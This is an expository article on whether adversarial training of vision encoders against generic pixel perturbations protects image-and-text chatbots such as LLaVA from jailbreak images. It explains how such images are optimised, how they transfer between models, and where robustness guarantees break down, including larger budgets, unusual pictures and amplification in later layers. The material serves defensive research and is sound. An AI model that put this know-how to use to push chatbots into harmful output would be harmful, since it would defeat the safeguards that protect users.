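# Does robustness to generic perturbations transfer to goal-directed misuse attacks?

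## What a defence is trained against and what an attacker wants

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working as its developers intended when someone deliberately alters its input. Research on it developed around image classifiers, which can misidentify an object in a photograph after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. People who attack chatbots instead want the model to produce harmful text that it would normally refuse to write. Researchers now apply defences developed for image classifiers to chatbots, but they disagree about how much of the protection transfers.

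In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) used an existing method called TeCoA to train CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, to keep classifying photographs correctly while an adversary shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount. A vision encoder is the part of an image-and-text model that turns a picture into the vectors its language model reads. The training involved no harmful text. They then put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5, an open image-and-text chatbot, and attacked the chatbot with images built to make it comply with harmful requests. At one attack strength, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 28 of 40 prompts with the original encoder and to 14 with the TeCoA encoder, the same number as with an unaltered picture. The team credited robust encoders with helping to defend LLaVA against jailbreaks, but called the evaluation preliminary and warned that it might overestimate robustness.

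### The parts of a threat model

The training and the attack in this case differ in several respects, which a threat model can list by stating what an attacker wants, what it may change, how much, and what it knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sorts these assumptions into goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argues that without them a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks. A finer division into five parts is more useful for examining whether robustness carries over.

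The attacker's objective is the quantity that the attacker tries to raise or lower. In TeCoA training the attacker tried to raise classification error, while the jailbreaker tried to raise the probability of harmful text. The perturbation set is all the altered inputs an attacker may submit in place of the original. The budget, ε, limits the size of a perturbation. For images it is usually the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written as a fraction of 255 because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At ε = 4/255, a value of 100 may become anything from 96 to 104. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the encoder in the LLaVA test at 4/255 and ran the jailbreak attacks at 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. Small size is not always the right limit. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, which can be altered in any way that evades the detector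 as long as it still works as malware.

Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the whole model, to black-box access, where it can only send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues insist on assuming an attacker who knows how the defence works, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. The fifth part is search effort. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add computational effort to the usual list of attacker capabilities, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) breaks effort down into limits on queries, computing resources and time. Effort alone can change how safe a model looks. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to output one exact sentence, they ran 10,000 steps of optimisation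 because the same attack did much worse with 500.

Two success rates are therefore comparable only if their threat models match. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about attack results in general. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who defeats a defence by stepping outside its stated threat model has learned something important about its usefulness but has not refuted the claim made for it.

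### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to be as damaging as possible, so that the model learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. Over n training examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

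Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation added to the input. The subscript i counts the examples, 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the weights to make that loss as small as possible.

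If training drives the inner maximum close to zero, no permitted perturbation can fool the model on the data in question. This guarantee covers only 𝒮 and L. In TeCoA, L is a classification loss. Schlarmann and colleagues also proposed FARE, in which L is the squared distance between the encoder's vectors for the altered picture and the original encoder's vectors for the clean one, so it uses no labels or text. A jailbreaker maximises a different objective from either of these. Carlini and colleagues argued that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, but that a model lacking the first will almost certainly lack the second.

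For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when an attacker uses it:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point near it. It uses the gradient ∇ₓL to find whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, then moves every value by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π returns any value that is more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted one, and the cycle repeats. Training is usually limited to a few rounds. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used three when they trained a whole image-and-text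 model this way, and 100 to 10,000 when they tested it.

PGD yields a lower bound on the worst damage, since it may miss a more damaging perturbation. To check how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better. However, they measured classification loss on small images. An attacker who uses PGD to raise the probability of harmful text runs the same algorithm on a different loss surface, so the restarts provide little evidence about what that attacker would find.

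### Untargeted, targeted and misuse objectives

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a busy street, and a user shows it to a chatbot. An untargeted attack succeeds if the chatbot's output is wrong in any way, for instance by calling the street a beach. A targeted attack succeeds only if the chatbot produces an output the attacker chose, such as a sentence telling the user to sell their stocks. For a classifier C with correct label y, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted condition as C(x′) ≠ y and the targeted one as C(x′) = y\*, where x′ is the altered image and y\* is the attacker's chosen label.

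Now suppose the user is the attacker and sends the same photograph with a request for help with fraud that the chatbot would ordinarily refuse. A misuse attack succeeds if the output falls anywhere in a class H of harmful outputs, so the condition is f(x′, p) ∈ H, where p is the request. The chatbot may still recognise the street correctly. In a presentation of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev lists misuse separately from integrity violations, which cause incorrect output, and describes misuse as deliberately getting round the owner's restrictions on how a system is used.

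The class H is enormous, since the same fraudulent scheme can be written as a numbered list, a story or a letter, in any language and at any length, and each version serves the attacker. Attackers usually optimise toward a few sample answers, but the attack often produces a different answer in H. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that some successful jailbreaks produced harmful, helpful text quite unlike the samples. Blocking particular sentences is therefore a narrower test of a defence than blocking everything in H. A targeted attack that produces its target is also a successful misuse attack if that target is in H, but the failure of one targeted attack, or of six, leaves the rest of H untested.

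H is also not clearly defined. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as harmful, that many answers fall between refusal and compliance, and that no standard distance measure captures the meaning of a text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Position* that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than the older ones. Researchers can check whether a classifier chose the wrong label by comparing two labels, but they need a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether a chatbot's answer belongs to H. Different judges can give different attack success rates for the same answers.

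### Random noise and optimised perturbations

A model can also be tested on random noise, which measures the average case, or the expected loss over randomly drawn perturbations. PGD instead aims at the worst case, the maximum in the formula above. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so testers would probably call the system flawless, but an attacker would search specifically for an input that makes it fail.

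Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA, with the ordinary CLIP encoder, against both random noise and optimised perturbations. Under random noise, the model largely kept the performance it had on clean images. Optimised perturbations at 8/255 cut its average captioning score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, from 100.3 to 5.1, and a stronger combination of attacks cut it to 1.1. The distinction between random and optimised perturbations becomes less clear when an attacker can try thousands of random variants and keep whichever works.

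Researchers use "generic" and "general" robustness to describe resistance to different kinds of perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues use "generic adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to optimised attacks on classification, but the tests that Carlini and colleagues recommend for "general robustness" are rotations, common image corruptions and random noise. Here, generic robustness means the stability of a model's outputs or features under perturbations chosen without a harmful goal. These perturbations are optimised except where random noise is mentioned.

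### Two senses of transfer

"Transfer" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model trained to resist attacks under one threat model also resists attacks under another. It can also mean that an input the attacker built using a model they can inspect works against a second model they cannot inspect.

The best-known study of the second kind is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024). They attacked more than 40 open image-and-text models, optimising each image to raise the probability of harmful and helpful answers to a whole set of prompts. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, scored the results. The image always jailbroke the model it was optimised on, in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the underlying language model had undergone safety training. It had almost no effect on other models,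 even those that shared the same vision encoder or language model, and optimising against eight models at once did not help. The exceptions were near-copies, models with identical starting weights and overlapping training data, where the harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight near-copies of a target together usually brought the target's score close to the maximum.

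Gupta and colleagues offered an explanation for why image jailbreaks often fail to transfer between models. If two networks compute the same function but the second holds its internal vectors in a rotated form, an altered input harms both equally. A perturbation added to the first network's internal vectors, however, will generally fail in the second, where the same direction has a different meaning. For a random rotation in d dimensions, the expected size of the effect that carries over is about √(2/(πd)) of the original, or roughly 1% at 4,096 dimensions, and it is as likely to help the target as to harm it. They suggest that a picture reaches the language model more like an internal perturbation than like text. In their experiments, text jailbreaks built on two image-and-text models worked on other models at rates from 0% to 100%, while image jailbreaks transferred only where the models'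 internal vectors lined up closely. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) has since reported image jailbreaks that transfer even to the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the failures of 2024 and 2025 look more like a limit of the methods then in use than a lasting barrier.

Schaeffer and colleagues' models were not robust in any useful sense, since each could be successfully attacked with an image built for it. A low success rate for images built for a different model is therefore weak evidence for a defence, because swapping one encoder for another may make those images fail even if the new encoder is just as easy to attack directly. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the TeCoA encoder with new jailbreak images built against each version of LLaVA, so their result is preliminary evidence about whether robustness transfers.

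Some researchers expect robustness to carry over to misuse attacks. Malik and colleagues, for example, write that it "generalizes to jailbreak threats". These researchers can argue that if an encoder's vectors barely move under any permitted perturbation, an attacker has little to exploit, whatever the attacker's goal. Skeptics answer that training protects a model only against the loss, perturbation set and budget it used, and that an attacker who wants harmful text can search for attacks the training didn't cover.

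## The case that robustness carries over to any goal

Suppose an encoder produced the same vectors for every permitted version of a picture. The language model behind it would receive the same input whichever version the attacker sent, so the attacker could not use the perturbation to obtain harmful text or anything else. Schlarmann et al. and Malik et al. build on encoders that come closer to this ideal than ordinary CLIP does. Schlarmann et al. expect one robust encoder to protect every vision task that relies on CLIP. The vectors of real encoders still change slightly, so the argument also needs a way to bound the harm that a small change can cause.

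### Untargeted and targeted robustness in classifiers

The rule is simplest for a classifier. If a classifier C keeps the correct label y for every permitted version of an image, then no permitted version can receive a wrong label y\* that an attacker has chosen:

$$C(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\delta\in\mathcal{S}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y^{*}\ \text{ for all }\delta\in\mathcal{S},\ y^{*}\neq y$$

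The same reasoning applies to a misuse attacker who would accept any label in a set H, as long as y is not in H. Across a collection of images, the best possible targeted attack therefore succeeds no more often than the best possible untargeted attack with the same perturbation set. Measured success rates can reverse this order because real searches can miss perturbations that work. When Schlarmann and colleagues measured classification accuracy under attack, they used a loss that targets particular wrong labels and noted that its untargeted version is weaker.

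The converse does not hold, because a model can resist attacks aimed at particular wrong answers and still be vulnerable to untargeted attacks. For example, an attacker might be able to make a classifier label a photograph of a cat "lynx" but never "aeroplane", so a tester who tried only "aeroplane" would find the classifier robust. LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder behaved similarly. At 4/255 it never produced any of six target sentences, but untargeted attacks at the same budget cut its captioning score on COCO, a standard set of photographs, from 88.3 to 35.3. To infer untargeted robustness from targeted tests, a tester would have to rule out every wrong answer, which means 999 targets for a classifier with 1,000 labels and an unmanageable number for a chatbot.

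This asymmetry is a reason to train against untargeted attacks. An attacker who wants any error has the easiest task, and a defence that stops that attacker also stops everyone with a narrower aim.

### A bound on any harmful output

A chatbot can word a correct answer in many ways, so identical text for every permitted picture is too much to ask. A more suitable requirement is that the probabilities of its possible answers stay stable. Total variation measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes:

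$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}|P(y)-Q(y)|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. Now let Pₓ be the distribution of a chatbot's answers to a fixed request when it sees picture x. If no permitted perturbation shifts this distribution by more than t in total variation, then for any set H of harmful answers

$$P_{x+\delta}(H)\ \le\ P_{x}(H)+t$$

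The proof takes one step, because H is one of the sets A over which the maximum is taken. If t = 0.02 and a chatbot gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on the original picture, it gives one at most 3% of the time on any permitted version.

The bound doesn't require defining H in advance. Judges disagree about which answers are harmful, but the bound holds for each judge's version of H, with that judge's own clean baseline. It also holds no matter how long the attacker searches or what loss they use. This is the strongest form of the case for transfer, because the defender doesn't need to know anything about the attacker's goal.

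### How the bound weakens over long answers

Chatbots write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that, whatever the text so far, a permitted perturbation shifts the distribution of the next token by at most s. Imagine running the chatbot on the original picture and on the altered one side by side, with their random choices linked so that the two runs agree as often as possible. At each step they pick the same token with probability at least 1 − s, so after n tokens the two texts are still identical with probability at least (1 − s)ⁿ. The shift over the whole text is therefore at most

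$$t\ \le\ 1-(1-s)^{n}$$

With s = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, which is too weak to be useful. It cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because some cases reach it. If a chatbot never writes a certain word when it sees the original picture, but under attack writes it with probability 1% at every step, the word appears somewhere in 100 tokens about 63% of the time. Keeping the bound for 100 tokens below 5% would require s to be about 0.0005.

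A defender can reply that misuse often depends on the first few words. A refusal may take only five tokens to establish, and over five tokens the same s gives a bound of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If the chatbot opens with a refusal 98% of the time on the original picture, it does so at least 93% of the time on any permitted version. The defender must then assume that a chatbot that starts to refuse will keep refusing, which the five-token bound does not guarantee because the altered picture influences every later token.

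### TeCoA, FARE and the movement of features

To apply the bound to an image-and-text model, a defender has to relate t to the encoder. Let φ(x) be the encoder's feature vector for picture x, and let d be the furthest that any permitted perturbation can move it. If the answer distribution changes by at most K (a Lipschitz constant) for each unit the feature vector moves, then t ≤ K·d. Training the encoder alone can reduce d, but it doesn't change the layers that determine K.

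TeCoA reduces d only indirectly. CLIP comes with a text encoder ψ and classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of short texts t₁ to tₘ, such as "A photo of a dog", one for each class. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. TeCoA trains the image encoder to lower the usual classification loss on the most damaging permitted version z of each picture:

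$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{f_{y}(z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}e^{f_{k}(z)}},\qquad f_{k}(z)=\cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t_{k})\big)$$

FARE penalises the movement of the features directly. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, the loss for a picture x is

$$L=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \big\|\phi_{0}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|^{2}$$

The double bars give the length of a vector. Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons to expect this loss to help with tasks that TeCoA does not. First, TeCoA compares pictures only with the class names in ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, so training can distort features that matter for other categories. Second, TeCoA uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, while chatbots such as LLaVA use the length too. An attacker can therefore change any feature that the classification task does not use even when the TeCoA loss is low,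 whereas a low FARE loss means that the whole vector stays close to its original value.

The FARE loss also puts a direct limit on d. The unaltered picture is one of the permitted versions, so the new encoder's vectors for the clean picture and for any altered version both lie within √L of the same point, where L is the FARE loss. They can be at most 2√L apart. As L approaches zero, the new encoder also reproduces the original's vectors on clean pictures, which is why Schlarmann's team could put it into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. They proved a related result for classification, in which the cosine similarity between a picture and any text changes by at most

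$$\frac{2\,\big\|\phi_{0}(x)-\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|\phi_{0}(x)\|,\,\|\phi(x)\|\big)}$$

when FARE training replaces φ₀ with φ. They used the inequality for clean pictures, but it holds for any two vectors, so it also limits how far an altered picture can drift toward the wrong class name.

Results on ordinary tasks fit this account. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 102.4 for captioning clean COCO photographs with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA, against 115.5 with the original CLIP. FARE training used no labels, yet it raised average accuracy under attack at 4/255 from zero to 32.4% on 13 classification datasets outside ImageNet, slightly above TeCoA's 31.9%. Robustness to attacks that move features had carried over to attacks that cause classification errors. The transfer was far from complete, since FARE's accuracy on clean pictures from the same datasets was 61.1%.

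Malik and colleagues accept the general argument but think FARE limits how robust an encoder can become by keeping its features close to those of the original CLIP. They instead took an encoder adversarially trained on image-text pairs from the web and trained LLaVA to use its features. After further adversarial training of the layers behind the encoder, the features of clean and attacked images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for ordinary CLIP.

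Two of their other experiments suggest that the encoder is the attacker's main route into the model. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's average score on two captioning tests and a question-answering test was 53.6 with a robust encoder alone, but 12.7 when it also read features from ordinary CLIP. In the other experiment, they trained LLaVA adversarially but left the ordinary CLIP encoder unchanged. The captioning score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack stayed close to zero. The later layers evidently could not learn to compensate for features that an attacker could change so easily. These experiments measured captions and answers to questions about pictures, so they are better evidence of where the weakness lies for untargeted attacks than for attacks meant to produce harmful text.

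### From robust features to robust tasks

Research that predates image-and-text chatbots found that a robust encoder can pass on some of its robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) froze the features of a classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They then trained a new final layer on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes. Accuracy under attack on the new task was 17.7%, compared with zero when they started from a classifier without adversarial training. A model adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself reached 45.8%. In a separate test on a single dataset, retraining only the last layers preserved robustness, but robustness dropped suddenly once they retrained enough of the earlier layers. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with FARE also keeps the robust features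 frozen, which is the condition under which robustness carried over in these tests.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, supplied a proof for the case in which the new task adds one linear layer, a matrix of weights W, to the features g(x). For n test images and a loss ℓ that changes by at most C per unit of change in the model's output,

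$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\ell\big(Wg(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)-\ell\big(Wg(x_i),y_i\big)\Big]\ \le\ C\,L(W)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_{2}$$

The left side is the average extra loss that an attacker can cause. On the right, L(W) measures the size of the weights, and the sum is the average maximum movement in the features. The product C·L(W) corresponds to K. The attacker's goal enters only through ℓ, so the inequality covers any goal that can be written as a loss of this kind. A defender can also estimate the feature movement from unlabelled images before choosing a task.

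In practice the bound is loose. For a robust CIFAR-100 model moved to CIFAR-10, it allows the loss to rise by about 8.6, while the attack that Nern's team ran raised it by 0.74. They also proved that a classifier keeps its label on an image if, for every rival class, the features move less than the correct class's margin over that rival divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights. Only 13.4% of the CIFAR-10 images met this condition, and the classifier withstood attack on all of them. Overall, it withstood attack on 42.2% of the images.

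More troublingly, they found that robust features can be much less stable on unfamiliar pictures. Features from a robust ImageNet model moved by an average of 1.27 under attack on ImageNet itself, but by 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. A new linear layer on these features classified 87% of the clothing images correctly without an attack and none under attack. On Intel Image, a set of scene photographs closer to those in ImageNet, the features moved by 2.75 and accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 85.3%. An encoder's stability therefore depends on the kind of picture as well as the encoder.

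Later theoretical work reaches similar conclusions under other assumptions. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyses a simplified network whose inputs combine a few hidden features. There, an adversarially pre-trained model can remain robust on a new task after training on clean data for that task. Ordinary pre-training can leave the model vulnerable even when the pre-training loss has been minimised. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) bounds a new classifier's loss under attack by its clean loss plus the encoder's adversarial contrastive loss, a measure of how well the encoder still matches related inputs under attack.

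None of these theorems shows that stability in LLaVA's encoder carries through to its answers. Nern and colleagues explicitly exclude nonlinear layers on top of the features, and LLaVA puts a projection and an entire language model there. LLaVA's last layer is linear, so their inequality could apply if g included everything before that layer, but the defender would then have to show that the language model's internal vectors are stable as well as the encoder's.

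### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing offers a way round this gap. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every picture before the model sees it. If the attacker shifts the picture by δ, the noisy versions of the original and the altered picture form two overlapping clouds whose total variation is exactly

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_{2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

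where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. No later processing can increase total variation, so this value serves as t for the model's answers, however steeply its layers respond to their inputs. With σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖₂ = 0.1, t is about 8%.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied smoothing directly to misuse. They sampled LLaVA 1.6's answers to a harmful request on many noisy copies of a picture, had another language model label each answer harmful or harmless, and took the majority verdict. If a share p > ½ of the answers is harmless, no perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change that verdict. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 this radius is about 1.16, which is small compared with the budgets in FARE training. On a 224 × 224 colour picture with pixel values scaled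 from 0 to 1, changing every value by 4/255 gives ‖δ‖₂ ≈ 6.1, so the guarantee covers an even change of only up to about 0.8/255 per value.

The guarantee also applies to the majority verdict, so an individual answer can still be harmful. Computing the guarantee is slow, taking about 38 seconds for 1,000 samples on four A100 graphics processors. Using 100 samples took 2.8 seconds but certified only about 60% of the radius.

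Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the encoder's features over noisy copies instead. Let Ŝ be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the features withstand random noise, equal to half of one plus the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean features. If Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) > ε/σ, then for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε the cosine similarity between the attacked, averaged features and the original clean features is at least

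$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S})-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

For Ŝ = 0.95 and ε/σ = 0.5, this is about 0.75. The guarantee covers classification and image search, which compare vectors by cosine similarity, but not the text a language model generates. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes certifying the whole path from image to generated text as still challenging.

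### Four premises

Outside smoothing, the case for transfer to misuse attacks rests on four premises.

The bound on t applies only if the attacker stays inside the perturbation set that the defender used in training. If the attacker uses a larger budget or rewrites the request, the model may be robust or fragile for unrelated reasons. The starting picture also matters. Someone who wants to defraud a user through an altered photograph has to work with a picture that looks natural, but a user who wants harmful text can upload anything. Nern and colleagues' clothing images suggest that an unusual picture could make a robust encoder's features much easier to move, even when the perturbation is within budget.

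The search during training must also have found nearly the worst perturbation. FARE's loss is defined by an exact maximum, but ten steps of projected gradient descent give only a lower estimate of it. If the search misses a perturbation that moves the features much further, the true d and t are larger than the defender's figures, and an attacker may find that perturbation. The training objective also sums losses across pictures, so the total can be small even when the features of a few pictures move a lot.

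The later layers must not amplify the movement that remains. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees and a distance of 0.32. Ordinary CLIP's similarity of 0.53 corresponds to a distance of 0.97. To keep t below 5% at a distance of 0.32, K, the change in the answer distribution per unit of movement, could be no more than about 0.16. If K is much larger, a small movement in the right direction could turn a refusal into compliance, even while the model's captions remain accurate. Malik and colleagues measured the similarity of the features but not K.

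Finally, the output must be harmless before anyone perturbs the picture, because the bound limits only the increase above the clean baseline. A chatbot that complied with every harmful request, whatever the picture, could be robust by this measure. In Schlarmann and colleagues' jailbreak test with an unaltered picture, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 prompts with the original encoder, 13 with FARE and 14 with TeCoA. Even t = 0 would not have prevented those answers. Seferis and colleagues could not certify one prompt because LLaVA's answers to it were mostly harmful without any attack.

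## The case that robustness is specific to the training threat

Researchers who doubt that robustness transfers argue that adversarial training removes only the weaknesses that the attack used in training can find. The other weaknesses remain, and in some experiments they get worse. These researchers deny that training on a generic measure, such as classification accuracy, produces a chatbot whose answer probabilities barely change, though they can accept that such a chatbot would be safe from every attacker.

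### A counterexample with two features

Imagine an encoder that turns a picture x into two numbers, w₁·x and w₂·x, each a weighted sum of the pixel values. A classifier reads only the first number. The second drives harmful text, and the chatbot complies with a harmful request once an attacker has raised it by 2. If the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation pushes every pixel in the direction given by the sign of its weight:

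$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ |w\cdot\delta|\ =\ \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$$

Suppose the absolute weights add up to 20 in w₁ and 500 in w₂. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 4/255, a perturbation can change the first number by at most 0.31 and the second by at most 7.8. If the classifier's margin is 0.5, no permitted perturbation changes its label. But an attacker could raise the second number far past the harm threshold of 2, and would need a perturbation of only about 1/255 to reach that threshold.

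More training on classification would leave the sum at 500, because the classification loss does not depend on w₂. To protect the chatbot at 4/255, the defender would have to bring that sum below 127.5.

Random noise would not reveal the problem either. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so an average weight of only 0.0033 gives a sum of about 500. If the weights are equal in size, random changes of ±4/255 mostly cancel out and typically move the second number by about 0.02.

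The example applies most directly to TeCoA's classification loss. Under FARE, which penalises movement in any feature, the second number alone could add about 61 to the loss, and training would shrink w₂. But if FARE reduced both sums to 20 and the language model then multiplied the second number by 10, the remaining shift of 0.31 would become 3.1 and cross the threshold. This case violates the premise that later layers do not amplify small movements.

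Real encoders compute many features through shared layers, so training that makes one feature robust may make others robust too. Transfer can fail completely according to the algebra, but finding out how often it does requires experiments.

### Early tests of transfer between perturbation types

The first large experiments on this question kept the attacker's objective fixed and varied the perturbation set. Three of the sets limit the size of a perturbation using different norms. L∞, the usual choice, limits the largest change to any pixel value, L2 limits the ‖δ‖₂ used in randomised smoothing, and L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker can change a few pixels drastically under an L1 limit but not under an L∞ limit.

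*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) trained image classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against these three types and two others, JPEG and elastic. The JPEG attack changes the frequency values that JPEG compression stores, and the elastic attack warps the picture by moving pixels to nearby positions. The study trained classifiers against each type at a range of perturbation sizes, then tested every classifier against 32 combinations of type and size. Every attack tried to produce a wrong label drawn at random, so the training and test attackers differed only in the changes they could make.

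Transfer failed most clearly with elastic training. When the training attack's maximum pixel movement was four positions or more, accuracy generally rose against elastic attacks of that strength and fell against every other type. The team tested a wide range of attack sizes because a single badly matched pair of training and test sizes could make transfer look better or worse than it was. L2 training transferred better than L∞ training, with slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all other types.

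The same group extended the work in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), adding attacks that draw optimised fog, snow or striped noise over a picture. They scored each classifier on six attack types left out of its L∞ or L2 training. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

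Acc is the classifier's accuracy under attack A, and ATA is the best accuracy the team obtained by training directly against A. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as one trained for that attack.

An undefended classifier averaged 14.0 over the six unfamiliar attacks. L∞ training at 4/255 raised the average to 42.3, so a good deal of robustness transferred. Stronger training, at 32/255, raised the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the unfamiliar attacks to 31.8. A defender who measured only L∞ robustness would have chosen the stronger training and got less protection against the other attacks.

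L2 training reached 50.7, and training on L∞ and L2 together reached 50.9 but took twice the computation. Kang and colleagues found that the best classifier for each individual attack scored above 80, so the protection that transferred was far weaker than what direct training could provide.

### A proof that two robustness goals can conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that no training method could avoid these failures in a simple statistical model, so the choice of training method may not explain them.

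The model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02, so a single weak feature barely helps predict the class. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has mean 200 or −200, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

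One attacker has an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.04 in this example. Shifting every weak feature by 0.04 moves its mean from +0.02 to −0.02, so the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, while the strong feature hardly changes. The other attacker has an L1 budget of 2 and uses all of it to change the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spreading that budget over the weak features would move their sum by only 2 out of 200.

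A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attacker but fails against the L1 attacker, and one that adds up the weak features does the reverse. To show that no classifier resists both attackers, let a be the probability that a classifier outputs +1 when the strong feature looks like class +1 and the weak features look like class −1. Let b be the probability that it outputs +1 when the strong feature looks like class −1 and the weak features look like class +1.

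The L∞ attacker turns a true +1 example into the first mixture, where the classifier is right with probability a, and a true −1 example into the second, where it is right with probability 1 − b. For the L1 attacker the mixtures are the other way round. The two accuracies therefore add up to

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\big(a+1-b\big)}_{\text{under the }L_\infty\text{ attack}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\big(b+1-a\big)}_{\text{under the }L_1\text{ attack}}=1$$

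Every classifier averages exactly 50% accuracy against these two attacks, the same as guessing. Other perturbations within the budgets can only lower that accuracy. The conflict arises because a +1 example under one attack can look identical to a −1 example under the other, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

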